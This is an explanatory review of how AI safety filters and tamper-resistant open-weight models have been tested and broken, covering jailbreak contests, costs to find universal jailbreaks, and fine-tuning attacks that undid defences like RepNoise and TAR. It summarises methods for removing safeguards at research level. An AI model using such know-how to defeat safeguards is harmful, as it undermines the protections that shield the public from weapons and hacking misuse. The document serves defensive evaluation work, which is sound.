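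Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, using two of the jailbreaks that had worked on the older filters. The model's score fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other. The company did not find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find a jailbreak that lowers performance less.

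Anthropic remained careful in its public statements, writing that "no AI systems currently on the market have perfectly robust defenses". In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. Both companies responded with new mitigations.

### How long experts need

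The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests leading models, often with the developers' cooperation. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the later one's. The UK government described this as "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

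That figure comes from two systems, and the institute does not say that the same company made both. The expert found and applied an already public attack in the first test but had to invent a new one in the second, which accounts for part of the increase in time. The increase is still a real gain, because it means that the developer of the second system had blocked the known attacks.

The increase was also limited to a few subjects and companies. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the institute's attack team, said one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. Davies attributed the gains to deliberate investment in filters and training. More capable models were not much harder to break, and in data from a public contest,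 capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

Newer measurements don't show another increase of that size. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies's team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Hacking is probably harder to filter than biology, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, so six hours may be progress in that field.

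### Tests since the summer of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters against hacking as well as weapons. According to SC Media, a public contest with about 100,000 attempts over 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak, but two jailbreaks had worked on particular, simpler tasks. A private contest with 2,000 submissions produced none. The model was nevertheless offline for part of June after the US government restricted it over a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

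In July the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four companies' models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, combined known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by experts. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of requests in at least one of five fields, so a universal attack did not have to work on every request. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert-designed ones were universal. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 and 231 were. They found no universal attacks against Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

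FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used random attacks to estimate the cost of finding one universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools. The estimate was $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, it could establish only that the cost was more than $14,000, which it said was "not a certificate of safety". Newer models were not always safer. Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in four of the five fields, though it no longer had any in biology.

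FAR.AI's test left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence after each attempt. A determined expert would use such attacks, and the UK institute's experts are free to use them. FAR.AI's clean result for two models is therefore compatible with the institute's record of breaking everything it tested. FAR.AI measured how well the models resist someone who tries many combinations of known techniques, and the difference between $58 and $14,000 is informative about that resistance.

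Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 said the company had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". This is a narrower claim than having found no jailbreak, and it depends on what counts as critical. Anthropic also acknowledged in the card that its filters against hacking would keep blocking some harmless or borderline uses. It had chosen a wider margin of safety for these filters because of the model's increased hacking abilities, and was still working to improve them.

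### Always bypassed, but harder to bypass

On a pessimistic reading of this record, every filter fails once skilled enough people attack it. The UK institute's results directly support this reading, as does the two-stage filter that withstood Anthropic's contest but not attacks by experts outside it. Most versions without a known universal jailbreak have had no more than months of testing. Given this evidence, nobody should make an absolute claim about a hosted filter, and Anthropic has not made one for its Constitutional Classifiers.

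Good evidence also supports the optimistic reading that attackers now need much more effort to get past filters. This extra effort matters most for the person Anthropic had in mind, who has no expertise and needs many reliable answers. The institute expects a novice would take far longer than its own experts did. But seven hours is less than a day's work for one specialist, so the same filter offers little protection against a government or a well-funded group.

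Time to discovery also doesn't measure how long a bypass keeps working. A published method was enough to undo Denuvo's protection, but the developer of a hosted filter can use a published jailbreak to fix the filter for every user. A jailbreak kept private or shared within a small group could last much longer, unless the developer notices it in its own traffic.

A filter that costs $14,000 to beat does not stop an attacker who can get similar help from another company's model for $58. Even if every company matched the strongest filters, the benefit would be temporary, because other developers eventually release open-weight models with the same abilities, and users can switch off their filters. The UK AI Security Institute calls the time before open models catch up an "adaptation buffer", in which governments and companies can prepare for a dangerous ability to become cheap and common. Its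 report put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. To last longer than that, a safeguard has to survive inside the open model itself.

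## The first tamper-resistant language models and their re-testing, 2022 to 2024

Safety training teaches a model to refuse by changing the same weights that hold everything else it has learned, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further until it stops refusing.

### Why trained refusals are fragile

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi, a computer scientist at Princeton, and colleagues found that refusals broke down after only a handful of fine-tuning steps, according to Tamirisa and colleagues. Qi's team also warned in the title of its paper that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". The same year, another team used fine-tuning to remove the protections of GPT-4, a hosted model.

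In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) describe an early case outside the laboratory, in which someone fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on mostly toxic posts from the internet forum 4chan and had it post there. They also point to Meta's model Llama, which leaked online although Meta had restricted access to it. They conclude that developers should expect a model's weights to become public eventually, and should make the weights themselves as harmless as possible.

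Refusals seem to be easy to remove because safety training leaves the harmful knowledge in the model. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, cite earlier findings that such training mostly affects a small share of the weights and teaches the model to avoid using what it knows. They tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether the text it is processing is harmful. Harmful fine-tuning did not make the probe any more accurate, which suggests that an attacker only needs to bring out knowledge the model already has.

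Rosati and colleagues gave one copy of Meta's Llama 2 additional training on refusing 10,000 harmful questions, but this didn't protect it when they attacked it by fine-tuning. It ended up at least as harmful as a copy without the additional training.

### Self-destructing models

Henderson and colleagues at Stanford University first posted their proposal in November 2022. They wanted a model that remains useful for its intended purpose but is so hard to adapt to a known harmful task that an attacker "would rather start from scratch". An ideal model would give the attacker no advantage over a network with random weights. They aimed to increase the effort an attacker would need and did not promise to make the harmful task impossible.

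Their method relies on the loss, a number that measures how badly a model does at a task. Ordinary training changes the weights, written θ, to lower the loss. In each round of the new method, the developer plays the attacker and fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for K steps, which produces a series of altered weights θ₁ to θ_K. The developer then goes back to the original weights and adjusts them to

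minimise L_useful(θ) − (1/K) · [L_harmful(θ₁) + … + L_harmful(θ_K)]

The first term keeps the model good at the useful task. The second is the simulated attacker's average loss, which training pushes up because of the minus sign. After many rounds, the weights should be a poor starting point for anyone who tries to learn the harmful task. Training a model for how it will respond to later training is called meta-learning.

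The team ran a small experiment with a tiny language model and a collection of professional biographies. The useful task was to identify each person's profession, and the harmful one was to identify their gender after the team had replaced all pronouns with "they". The attacker could make 50 attempts with different settings, each of up to 1,000 steps. Even the best attempt left the protected model no better at identifying gender than a model that started from random weights. An older method without simulated attacks made no difference. Simulating only 16 steps in training was enough to withstand the much longer attacks, which was encouraging for use on large models, where each simulated step takes a lot of computation.

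Henderson and colleagues made modest claims, in keeping with their modest experiment. They wrote that the method could "largely prevent" the harmful use in this setting, but warned against over-confidence. They expected attackers to learn to overcome some of these techniques. A developer would also have to know in advance which task to block and collect examples of it.

### RepNoise

Rosati and colleagues first posted their defence, Representation Noising or RepNoise, in May 2024. They considered meta-learning potentially too expensive for large language models, so RepNoise does not simulate attacks. It tries to destroy the knowledge that an attack would bring out. The developer trains the model to

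minimise ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

The first term, ℓ_stability, is the model's loss on harmless text, which training lowers to keep the model useful. The last term, ℓ_ascent, is its loss on harmful text, and the minus sign again means that training raises it. The team found that training with only these two terms made the model less likely to write harmful text, but mostly changed its last few layers, the final stages of its calculation. The earlier layers still held the harmful information, and strong attacks recovered it.

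The middle term, ℓ_noise, is the new part. At every layer, a model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers called representations. ℓ_noise measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise, so lowering it pushes them towards noise throughout the network. If they carried no information, an attacker would have nothing to recover. The constants α and β set how much each term counts.

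The team tested RepNoise on a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.05 before any attack. Attacks with up to 10,000 harmful examples raised the unprotected model's score to between 0.47 and 0.74, but the RepNoise model's score only to between 0.08 and 0.13. RepNoise barely affected general ability. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 46 to 45 per cent, and people could still fine-tune it for harmless tasks. When the team left the first ten layers out of the defensive training, the protection disappeared, which supported the idea that a defence has to reach deep into the network.

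Rosati and colleagues described RepNoise in their abstract as a defence "that operates even when attackers have access to the weights". They also reported that stronger attacks or a different collection of harmful questions could defeat it, and wrote that it "should not yet be considered as a comprehensive defence". Within about three months, Tamirisa and colleagues published the first outside test in the paper that introduced the next defence. They fine-tuned a RepNoise model and then tried standard jailbreaks on it, which succeeded 74.5 per cent of the time. The jailbreaks succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time on an ordinary refusal-trained model, but that model was a newer version of Llama, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

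### TAR and its August 2024 claim

Tamirisa and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 1 August 2024, according to its submission history. In their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), they returned to simulated attacks and applied them to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They mainly wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking out of the model.

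TAR has two stages. In the first, the developer scrambles the model's representations of the forbidden subject, much as RepNoise does. This lowers the model's score on the subject, but an attacker could easily reverse it. The second stage is meant to make the change last. In each of 750 rounds, the developer simulates fine-tuning attacks of up to 64 steps and adjusts the original weights to

minimise λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

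Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many such attacks. L_TR is a penalty that is high when an attack succeeds. L_retain penalizes the model for getting worse at harmless text, or for representing it differently from the model that entered the second stage. The two λ constants set the balance between resisting attacks and staying useful.

TAR's penalty differs from the one in self-destructing models. Tamirisa and colleagues found that when they trained the model to raise the attacker's loss, it learned to raise the loss sharply in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They therefore rewarded entropy instead, so that after a simulated attack the model would be as unsure as possible about the next word of a text on the forbidden subject. With this penalty, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any of the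 64 steps.

The team measured the result with multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge close to the dangerous material without asking for it directly. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. On biology, the unprotected model scored 70.5 per cent and the TAR model 24 per cent. After 28 different fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model averaged 31.3 per cent, while models with four other defences averaged between 57 and 60. TAR also lowered the score on questions about other subjects from 67.3 to 54.9 per cent, which the team called "a modest trade-off".

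In the abstract, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers "cannot remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and that tamper-resistance "is a tractable problem". The body of the paper reported that the longest attack ran for 5,000 steps and that TAR failed against two of the 28 attacks, both using the same class of fine-tuning. The abstract did not mention these failures. By a strict count, TAR's holding time was zero, because the paper that announced it also reported how it failed.

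TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals than at blocking forbidden knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks worked on the TAR version 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model.

### The re-test of December 2024

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, about seven months after RepNoise first appeared and four months after TAR did. The researchers came from Princeton and Google. They included Henderson, who had proposed self-destructing models, and Nicholas Carlini, who had co-written *Obfuscated Gradients*, a 2018 paper that broke defences for image classifiers. They chose these two defences because the developers of both had stated their threat models clearly and described when their defences failed.

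Qi and colleagues attacked the two teams' released models only by fine-tuning, which the original threat models allowed. Their attacks on TAR lasted 1,000 steps, the low end of the 1,000 to 5,000 that Tamirisa and colleagues had said a realistic attacker might use. They also contacted both teams to check that they were running the methods correctly.

The simplest change Qi and colleagues made to RepNoise's tests was to put the fine-tuning examples in random order and run each attack five times. Fine-tuning normally uses a random order, so two runs of the same attack can give different results. RepNoise's test software had this randomness turned off and gave the same result every time. At two of the three attack strengths, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

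They did the same with three of TAR's original attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third restored the biology score to about 45 per cent. In the re-test, the best of five runs exceeded 60 per cent for all three attacks, close to the unprotected model's score. The published figures were within the range of the new results, so the original teams had reported their runs accurately. But an attacker can run an attack repeatedly and keep the best result, so a defence that holds on most runs has still failed.

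Other small changes made the attacks more reliable. When Qi and colleagues ran them with a widely used training program instead of the original teams' own, RepNoise did no better than having no defence. A slight change to the training procedure made an erratic attack on TAR succeed every time. They traced TAR's effect largely to instability in the first few steps of the attacker's training, and an attack that avoided this instability succeeded. Tamirisa and colleagues had criticised the self-destructing objective for much the same weakness.

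The first TAR model scored about 25 per cent on the biology questions in their usual format. Without training the model further, Qi and colleagues put the same questions in a chat format and read the full answers, and the score rose above 45 per cent. The original test had not detected that the model still had much of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost.

Qi and colleagues also doubted that either method removes information, because training on unrelated material largely restored the knowledge in both cases. Such training could not bring back knowledge that was gone. This conflicts with Rosati and colleagues' earlier probe result, which showed less information about harm in the RepNoise model. A simple probe can miss information stored in a form it wasn't designed to detect, so the recovery is probably the better evidence.

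Finally, Qi and colleagues criticised the emphasis on average results. Of the 28 attacks on biology knowledge in TAR's tests, 20 were variations on one approach with the same training material. Only two used the class of fine-tuning that defeated TAR, so it had little effect on the average. An attacker will choose the method that works, and Qi and colleagues argued that a security claim should emphasise the worst case.

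### Damage to useful abilities

The original TAR paper had relied mainly on multiple-choice questions to measure how much the safeguard harmed the model's performance. Qi and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks and found much more damage. On school mathematics problems, the score fell from 74.4 per cent for the unprotected model to 4.8 per cent for the newer of two TAR models. On a programming test, it fell from 54.7 to 21.1 per cent. The TAR models often produced nonsense on these tasks.

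The newer model also gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" Both TAR models complied more often than the unprotected model with other kinds of harmful request. On one set, the unprotected model complied with 22.2 per cent of requests, the first TAR model with 58.3 per cent and the newer one with 32.2 per cent. Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR training may have erased some of the model's ordinary refusals.

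A developer could hardly have released either model as a general assistant. The resistance that TAR did show therefore came from a model that had lost many of the abilities attackers and ordinary users would want. In the later version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that attacks that failed to restore the forbidden knowledge also left the model bad at other subjects. They considered this acceptable because keeping the model useful is up to the attacker, but noted that a harmless user could spoil their own model in the same way by training it on material that touched on the forbidden subject.

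### Corrections and replies

Tamirisa and colleagues had found one fault before the re-test came out. On 14 October 2024 they announced on their code page, *Official Repository for "Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs"* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), that the data meant to preserve the model's harmless abilities contained a good deal of the biology material it was supposed to forget. They trained a new model on cleaned data and asked people to use it for evaluations. Qi and colleagues did so at their request, and confirmed that changing the question format no longer raised the model's score. The failures under repeated attacks and the garbled answers about microbiology came from this new model.

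Tamirisa and colleagues replied more fully in the version of the paper published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They confirmed that results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the examples. They had missed this because a piece of standard software had failed to vary the order as instructed, so their test attacks had used only orders already used in the model's defensive training. After they fixed this, the defence held consistently for 500 steps against nearly all their attacks but became unpredictable by 1,000.

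They changed the paper's claims to match:

| | August 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How long the abstract claims attackers fail | "thousands of steps" | "hundreds of steps" |
| The abstract's conclusion | tamper-resistance "is a tractable problem" | "progress on tamper-resistance is possible" |
| Attacker's budget in the threat model | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Usual length of a test attack | 1,000 steps, sometimes 5,000 | 500 steps |
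| Number of attacks | up to 28 | up to 26 |
| Average biology score after attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |

The August claim was therefore wrong within its own threat model, and Tamirisa and colleagues corrected it publicly within months. Like Nvidia with the RTX 3060, they narrowed their claim, but they also published the fault in their tests and repeated their measurements, running each attack three times.

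Even the revised abstract overstates the biology results. It says that attackers "cannot remove the safeguards" after hundreds of steps, but biology scores varied widely around the average of 35.2 per cent. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left the score at 30 per cent or lower, close to what guessing would score. Six raised it above 50 per cent, including one that reached 68 per cent, almost the unprotected model's 70.5. The defence did better on the other two subjects. No attack raised the chemistry score above 38 per cent or the hacking score above 36, compared with 47.8 and 46.4 for the unprotected model.

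Rosati and colleagues had less to retract, because they had already reported that strong attacks could defeat RepNoise. But in the re-test, RepNoise failed against attacks from their own main results, which showed it was weaker than they had thought. Qi and colleagues thanked Domenic Rosati and several members of the TAR team for comments on the re-test manuscript.

### What the defences achieved

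Qi and colleagues credited both teams with early progress and accepted that their methods may make attacks harder in some cases. TAR's figures support this. Most of the attacks that failed against it, including some that the developer had not simulated in training, succeeded against all the other defences in the same tests. Training against simulated attacks of 64 steps gave some protection against attacks of 500 steps.

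The defences may also help people who do not want to remove a safeguard. Qi and colleagues distinguish an attacker searching for one method that works from an ordinary user who might weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it. Protecting the ordinary user is easier and still worthwhile. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biology model on economics texts, its economics score rose by five percentage points and its forbidden biology score by only two. However, Qi and colleagues had restored the forbidden knowledge with other harmless material, so a developer could not promise that every kind of innocent training is safe. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) still treats removing harmful information from the weights as a separate line of defence, and credits RepNoise with shifting attention to it.

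Qi and colleagues mainly advised limiting claims to a stated threat model and naming the weight changes that a defence is built to resist. They compared this with the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it can't be opened. By that standard, TAR's 2025 claim to resist hundreds of steps is much better than the 2024 claim of "thousands", but it would also need to list the kinds of fine-tuning that still defeat TAR.

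Tamirisa and colleagues showed that they could fix a particular weakness once they knew about it. Adding one more type of simulated attack to the training cut the biology score after that attack from 58.7 to 29.7 per cent. But they found that weakness before they released the model, and a developer can't interrupt an attack on a model that someone has downloaded. They acknowledged in the 2025 paper that tamper-resistance "can eventually be circumvented".

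## Tamper resistance in open-weight models, 2025 and 2026

After Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR, its developers reduced the resistance they claimed from thousands of fine-tuning steps to hundreds. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues described a similar gap across the field. Developers report resistance to thousands of training examples, while second-party tests support resistance to several hundred steps. Fine-tuning usually removed ordinary safety training within dozens of steps, and the methods that lasted longer tended to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

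The gap is probably somewhat smaller than it sounds, because one figure is in training steps and the other is in examples, and each step covers a batch of several examples. With eight examples to a batch, 500 steps would cover 4,000 examples, which already counts as "thousands". (*TamperBench* repeats the finding with both figures in steps, which makes the gap look wider.) The difference in units can't explain the whole gap, though. TAR's developers reported resistance at 5,000 steps, but re-testers found that the defence failed at 1,000 steps.

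### Blocking harmful learning or making it backfire

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning, twelve of them published since 2025. An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and competent, and the paper sorts the defences by which of the two they try to prevent.

Most of the fifteen use what the survey calls anchoring, which is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. TAR and RepNoise are examples. Henderson and colleagues' self-destructing models also count, despite their name, because they block only the harmful task and leave the rest of the model working.

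Three newer defences are self-destructive in a fuller sense: they let the model learn harmful behaviour but try to make its general abilities collapse as it does so. One, SDD, trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that an attacker who trains this behaviour away should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions. Another, CTRAP, simulates one step of harmful training, then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message.

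Zloczower and colleagues found four kinds of training objective behind these strategies:

| What the developer trains the model to do | Examples | What the protection covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay safe when its weights or internal activity shift a little | Vaccine, VAA | Shifts up to a set size |
| Lose the useful structure in its representations of harmful text | RepNoise | The representations it has at release |
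| Withstand a simulated attack, or collapse after one | TAR, Booster, CTRAP | Attacks similar to the simulated one |
| Get worse at harmless tasks as it gets better at harmful ones | SDD, SEAM | The link between the two, as it stands at release |

For the first kind, the developer adjusts the weights θ to

minimise max L_align(θ + δ) + λ · L_capability(θ)

where the maximum is over every shift δ within a chosen limit. L_align is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well, and L_capability is its loss on ordinary tasks. This makes the model safe throughout a small neighbourhood of its released weights, but an attacker who keeps training will eventually leave that neighbourhood.

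The survey argues that the other three kinds have the same weakness. Each assumes a limited attacker, and nothing enforces the limit after release. The defender can prepare for longer attacks but must eventually stop and publish the weights, and the attacker can then train for longer still. This is a good reason to expect that protection will wear off, but it can't be used to predict how soon. TAR, for example, outlasted the short attacks its developers had simulated.

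### Letting the attack run on

To find out how soon, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences separately to each of four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned every defended model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers for three passes, or 3,375 steps. They repeated this at three learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, for a total of 72 runs. At 21 points in each run, an automatic judge scored from 0 to 1 how useful the model's replies to 1,000 other harmful requests would be to the person asking.

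The model was more harmful at the end than at release in all 72 runs. That count alone is weak evidence, because the smallest rise was only 0.022. The average rise of 0.372 is stronger evidence, as is the comparison with undefended models. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

The paper concludes that the defences mostly delay an attack. The delay often seems to have been short, because in most runs harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

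VAA, which gives extra weight to the safety examples that the model currently handles worst, was the main exception. It kept the Zephyr model's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout. But the defended Zephyr scored only 42.5 per cent on general knowledge and reasoning questions before any attack, against 66.4 per cent for the undefended version. On Qwen3, an attack raised harmfulness to a peak of 0.363 and then cut the general score from 45.5 to 25.5 per cent, roughly what guessing among four options would give. The attacker gained little there, although VAA was not designed to make the model self-destruct.

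CTRAP was designed to make a model lose its general abilities if someone fine-tuned it to be harmful, but on Zephyr it mostly failed. Harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while the general score fell only from 57.4 to 50.1 per cent. With Vaccine on Llama 2, the attack made the model more harmful and also raised its general score, from 45.1 to 53.7 per cent.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once, with one set of harmful examples. Qi and colleagues had shown that the order of the examples alone can change a result, so any single figure might differ in a repeat run. But 72 runs gave results in the same direction, which is unlikely to be chance. The experiment did not include RepNoise or any other defence that scrambles representations. It also can't show whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer attack.

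### A search for the worst case

Zloczower and colleagues varied only the length of a single attack, whereas *TamperBench* reports a search for the most effective attack on each model. Its developers, mainly at the University of Waterloo and the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested 21 open models under nine kinds of tampering. Six were harmful fine-tuning, two were fine-tuning on harmless material, and one disturbed the model's internal activity while it ran. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result.

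A result counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Without such a limit, the search can select models that comply with every request but are too damaged to be useful. Qwen3-8B's score, for example, fell from 59 to 18 per cent when the search did not account for ability.

Within the limit, all 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. (The scale also runs from 0 to 1, but the scores are not comparable with those of Zloczower and colleagues because the requests and attacks differed.) Preliminary tests on two larger models gave similar results. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93, so size does not seem to make models more resistant.

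Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 that other teams had released with built-in defences. TAR did best against the worst attack, with a score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But before any attack, it scored about 18 per cent on the knowledge test, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model. About eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Another defence, CRL, reduced the average damage from harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but did not change the average under malicious attacks.

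The team then built seven defences itself, each on three models, using the settings in the original papers. None withstood the full set of attacks. TAR lowered the average malicious score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Poor settings could have explained some of these failures, so the team tuned two of the defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a much weaker attack that lasted at most 64 steps and in which only 2 per cent of the training examples were harmful. Tuning helped a lot in some cases. On Qwen3-8B, tuned Booster cut the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But no version of either defence kept the score below 0.82 against a full-strength attack.

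*TamperBench* acknowledges that several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so these results don't necessarily refute their developers' claims. Booster might be useful to a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers and can check the training data, or to someone who adapts a model without meaning to remove its safeguards. But a developer who publishes weights cannot limit attackers to 64 steps.

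### A larger claim from 2026

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, Georgia Tech and two other institutes, introduces a defence called PATCHER. The paper reports that PATCHER cut the success rate of attacks by 67.5, 53.4 and 54.8 per cent on three sets of harmful requests, compared with the next-best method.

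PATCHER simulates attacks, as TAR does, but much longer ones. TAR's developers had to run a new simulated attack for every adjustment of the weights, which made long attacks too expensive. PATCHER runs one attack of 300 steps, records the total change δ that it made to the weights, and reuses that change for the next 1,000 steps of defensive training. In those steps the developer adjusts the weights to

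minimise α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ)

where L_safe is the model's loss on safe replies. The first term keeps the model safe after the recorded attack, and the second keeps it safe as released. The constant α, set at one half, divides the weight between them. The developers repeat the cycle 15 times. The whole process took a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training. The defence became much stronger as they lengthened the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps, but gained less beyond that.

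In the main test, they fine-tuned a small model with 1.5 billion parameters for 2,000 steps and repeated each attack five times with different random choices, which answers one of Qi and colleagues' criticisms. The attacker had 1,000 training examples, and 800 of them were harmless mathematics problems. After the attack, the model gave fully harmful answers to these shares of one set of requests:

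| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | Booster | TAR | PATCHER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same collection that PATCHER trained against | 56.0% | 57.4% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| Second collection | 70.4% | 68.2% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Third collection | 76.1% | 77.7% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

The advertised reductions all come from the first row, where the attacker drew examples from the collection the developers had used to simulate attacks. A real attacker can use any examples, and with the third collection PATCHER hardly helped on these requests, though it did somewhat better on the other two sets. The protection also weakened as the attacker's data set grew. These are the developers' own results, from an attack in which four-fifths of the material was harmless. Zloczower and colleagues trained on harmful material alone, for longer and with larger batches. PATCHER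 looks like an improvement over earlier defences against modest attacks, but the published evidence does not show that it would hold against a determined attacker.

Longer simulations also don't address every kind of attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that TAR and SEAM, a self-destruction defence, also failed against simpler attacks that involve no fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports similar results for a model with a self-destructive safeguard and another that had received safety training from the start. The number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands doesn't measure its resistance to such attacks.

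### Leaving the knowledge out

An attacker who removes a model's refusals gains only the knowledge in its weights. Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge after training, but Qi and colleagues' re-tests suggest that it usually stays in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to keep such knowledge out from the start. They removed text related to biological weapons from the training data and trained new models from scratch.

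They filtered hundreds of millions of documents in two stages. First, a simple program searched for words on a list that an AI model had compiled from scientific papers on the subject. More than 90 per cent of documents passed this stage. Any document with at least two listed words went to a small classifier, which determined whether it was actually about the forbidden subject. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

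The researchers also built a stricter filter, which skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had caught, about 8 or 9 per cent of the total. Both filters removed a lot of harmless biology text because the team preferred this to letting dangerous text through. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models did about as well as an unfiltered model on tests of unrelated abilities.

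The team measured dangerous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics close to biological weapons. The questions were partly guessable, since always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, so the team dropped those that other AI models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

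The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text it had removed. The attacks ran for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and took about 17 hours on two powerful processors. The filtered models resisted throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues put this at more than ten times the resistance of earlier defences. They compared filtering directly with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on harmful text. They left out TAR because it was expensive and fragile and had done badly in other teams' tests. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' dangerous knowledge.

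This is the best result so far for an open-weight safeguard, plausibly because the attacker had to teach the model the subject rather than just revive what it already knew. However, the models' developers ran the attacks themselves, and they say other attacks might work better.

They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount", since extra steps cost an attacker little. They think the harder part may be finding good text to train on. Building the public biology questions and the collections that go with them cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to gather. That argument is reasonable, but only the first attacker has to pay for such a collection, because whoever assembles it could share it, much as one person can share an altered model.

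An attacker can also get around filtering without training the model. The filtered models answered questions well when the team gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer, and a model connected to a search engine could find such text itself. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the supplied text, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

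How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the search. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search engine could find the text without an AI model, so the model may offer little extra help. Casper and colleagues, who include both lead researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, observe that human experts search their own subject better than novices do. A model that lacks knowledge of a subject might also search it badly, but they knew of no test of this on large models.

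Filtering also works better for some kinds of content than others. It seems to suit precise scientific knowledge found in a small share of documents. Models trained without toxic text have not been consistently harder to corrupt, perhaps because being rude or compliant takes no special knowledge. Whether filtering works for hacking is an open question, since the skills attackers want overlap so much with those that defenders and ordinary programmers need. Results on large models are also mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that one form of filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, had no training as chatbots and lagged behind other open models of their size, so the result may not carry over to leading models.

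### The market in altered models

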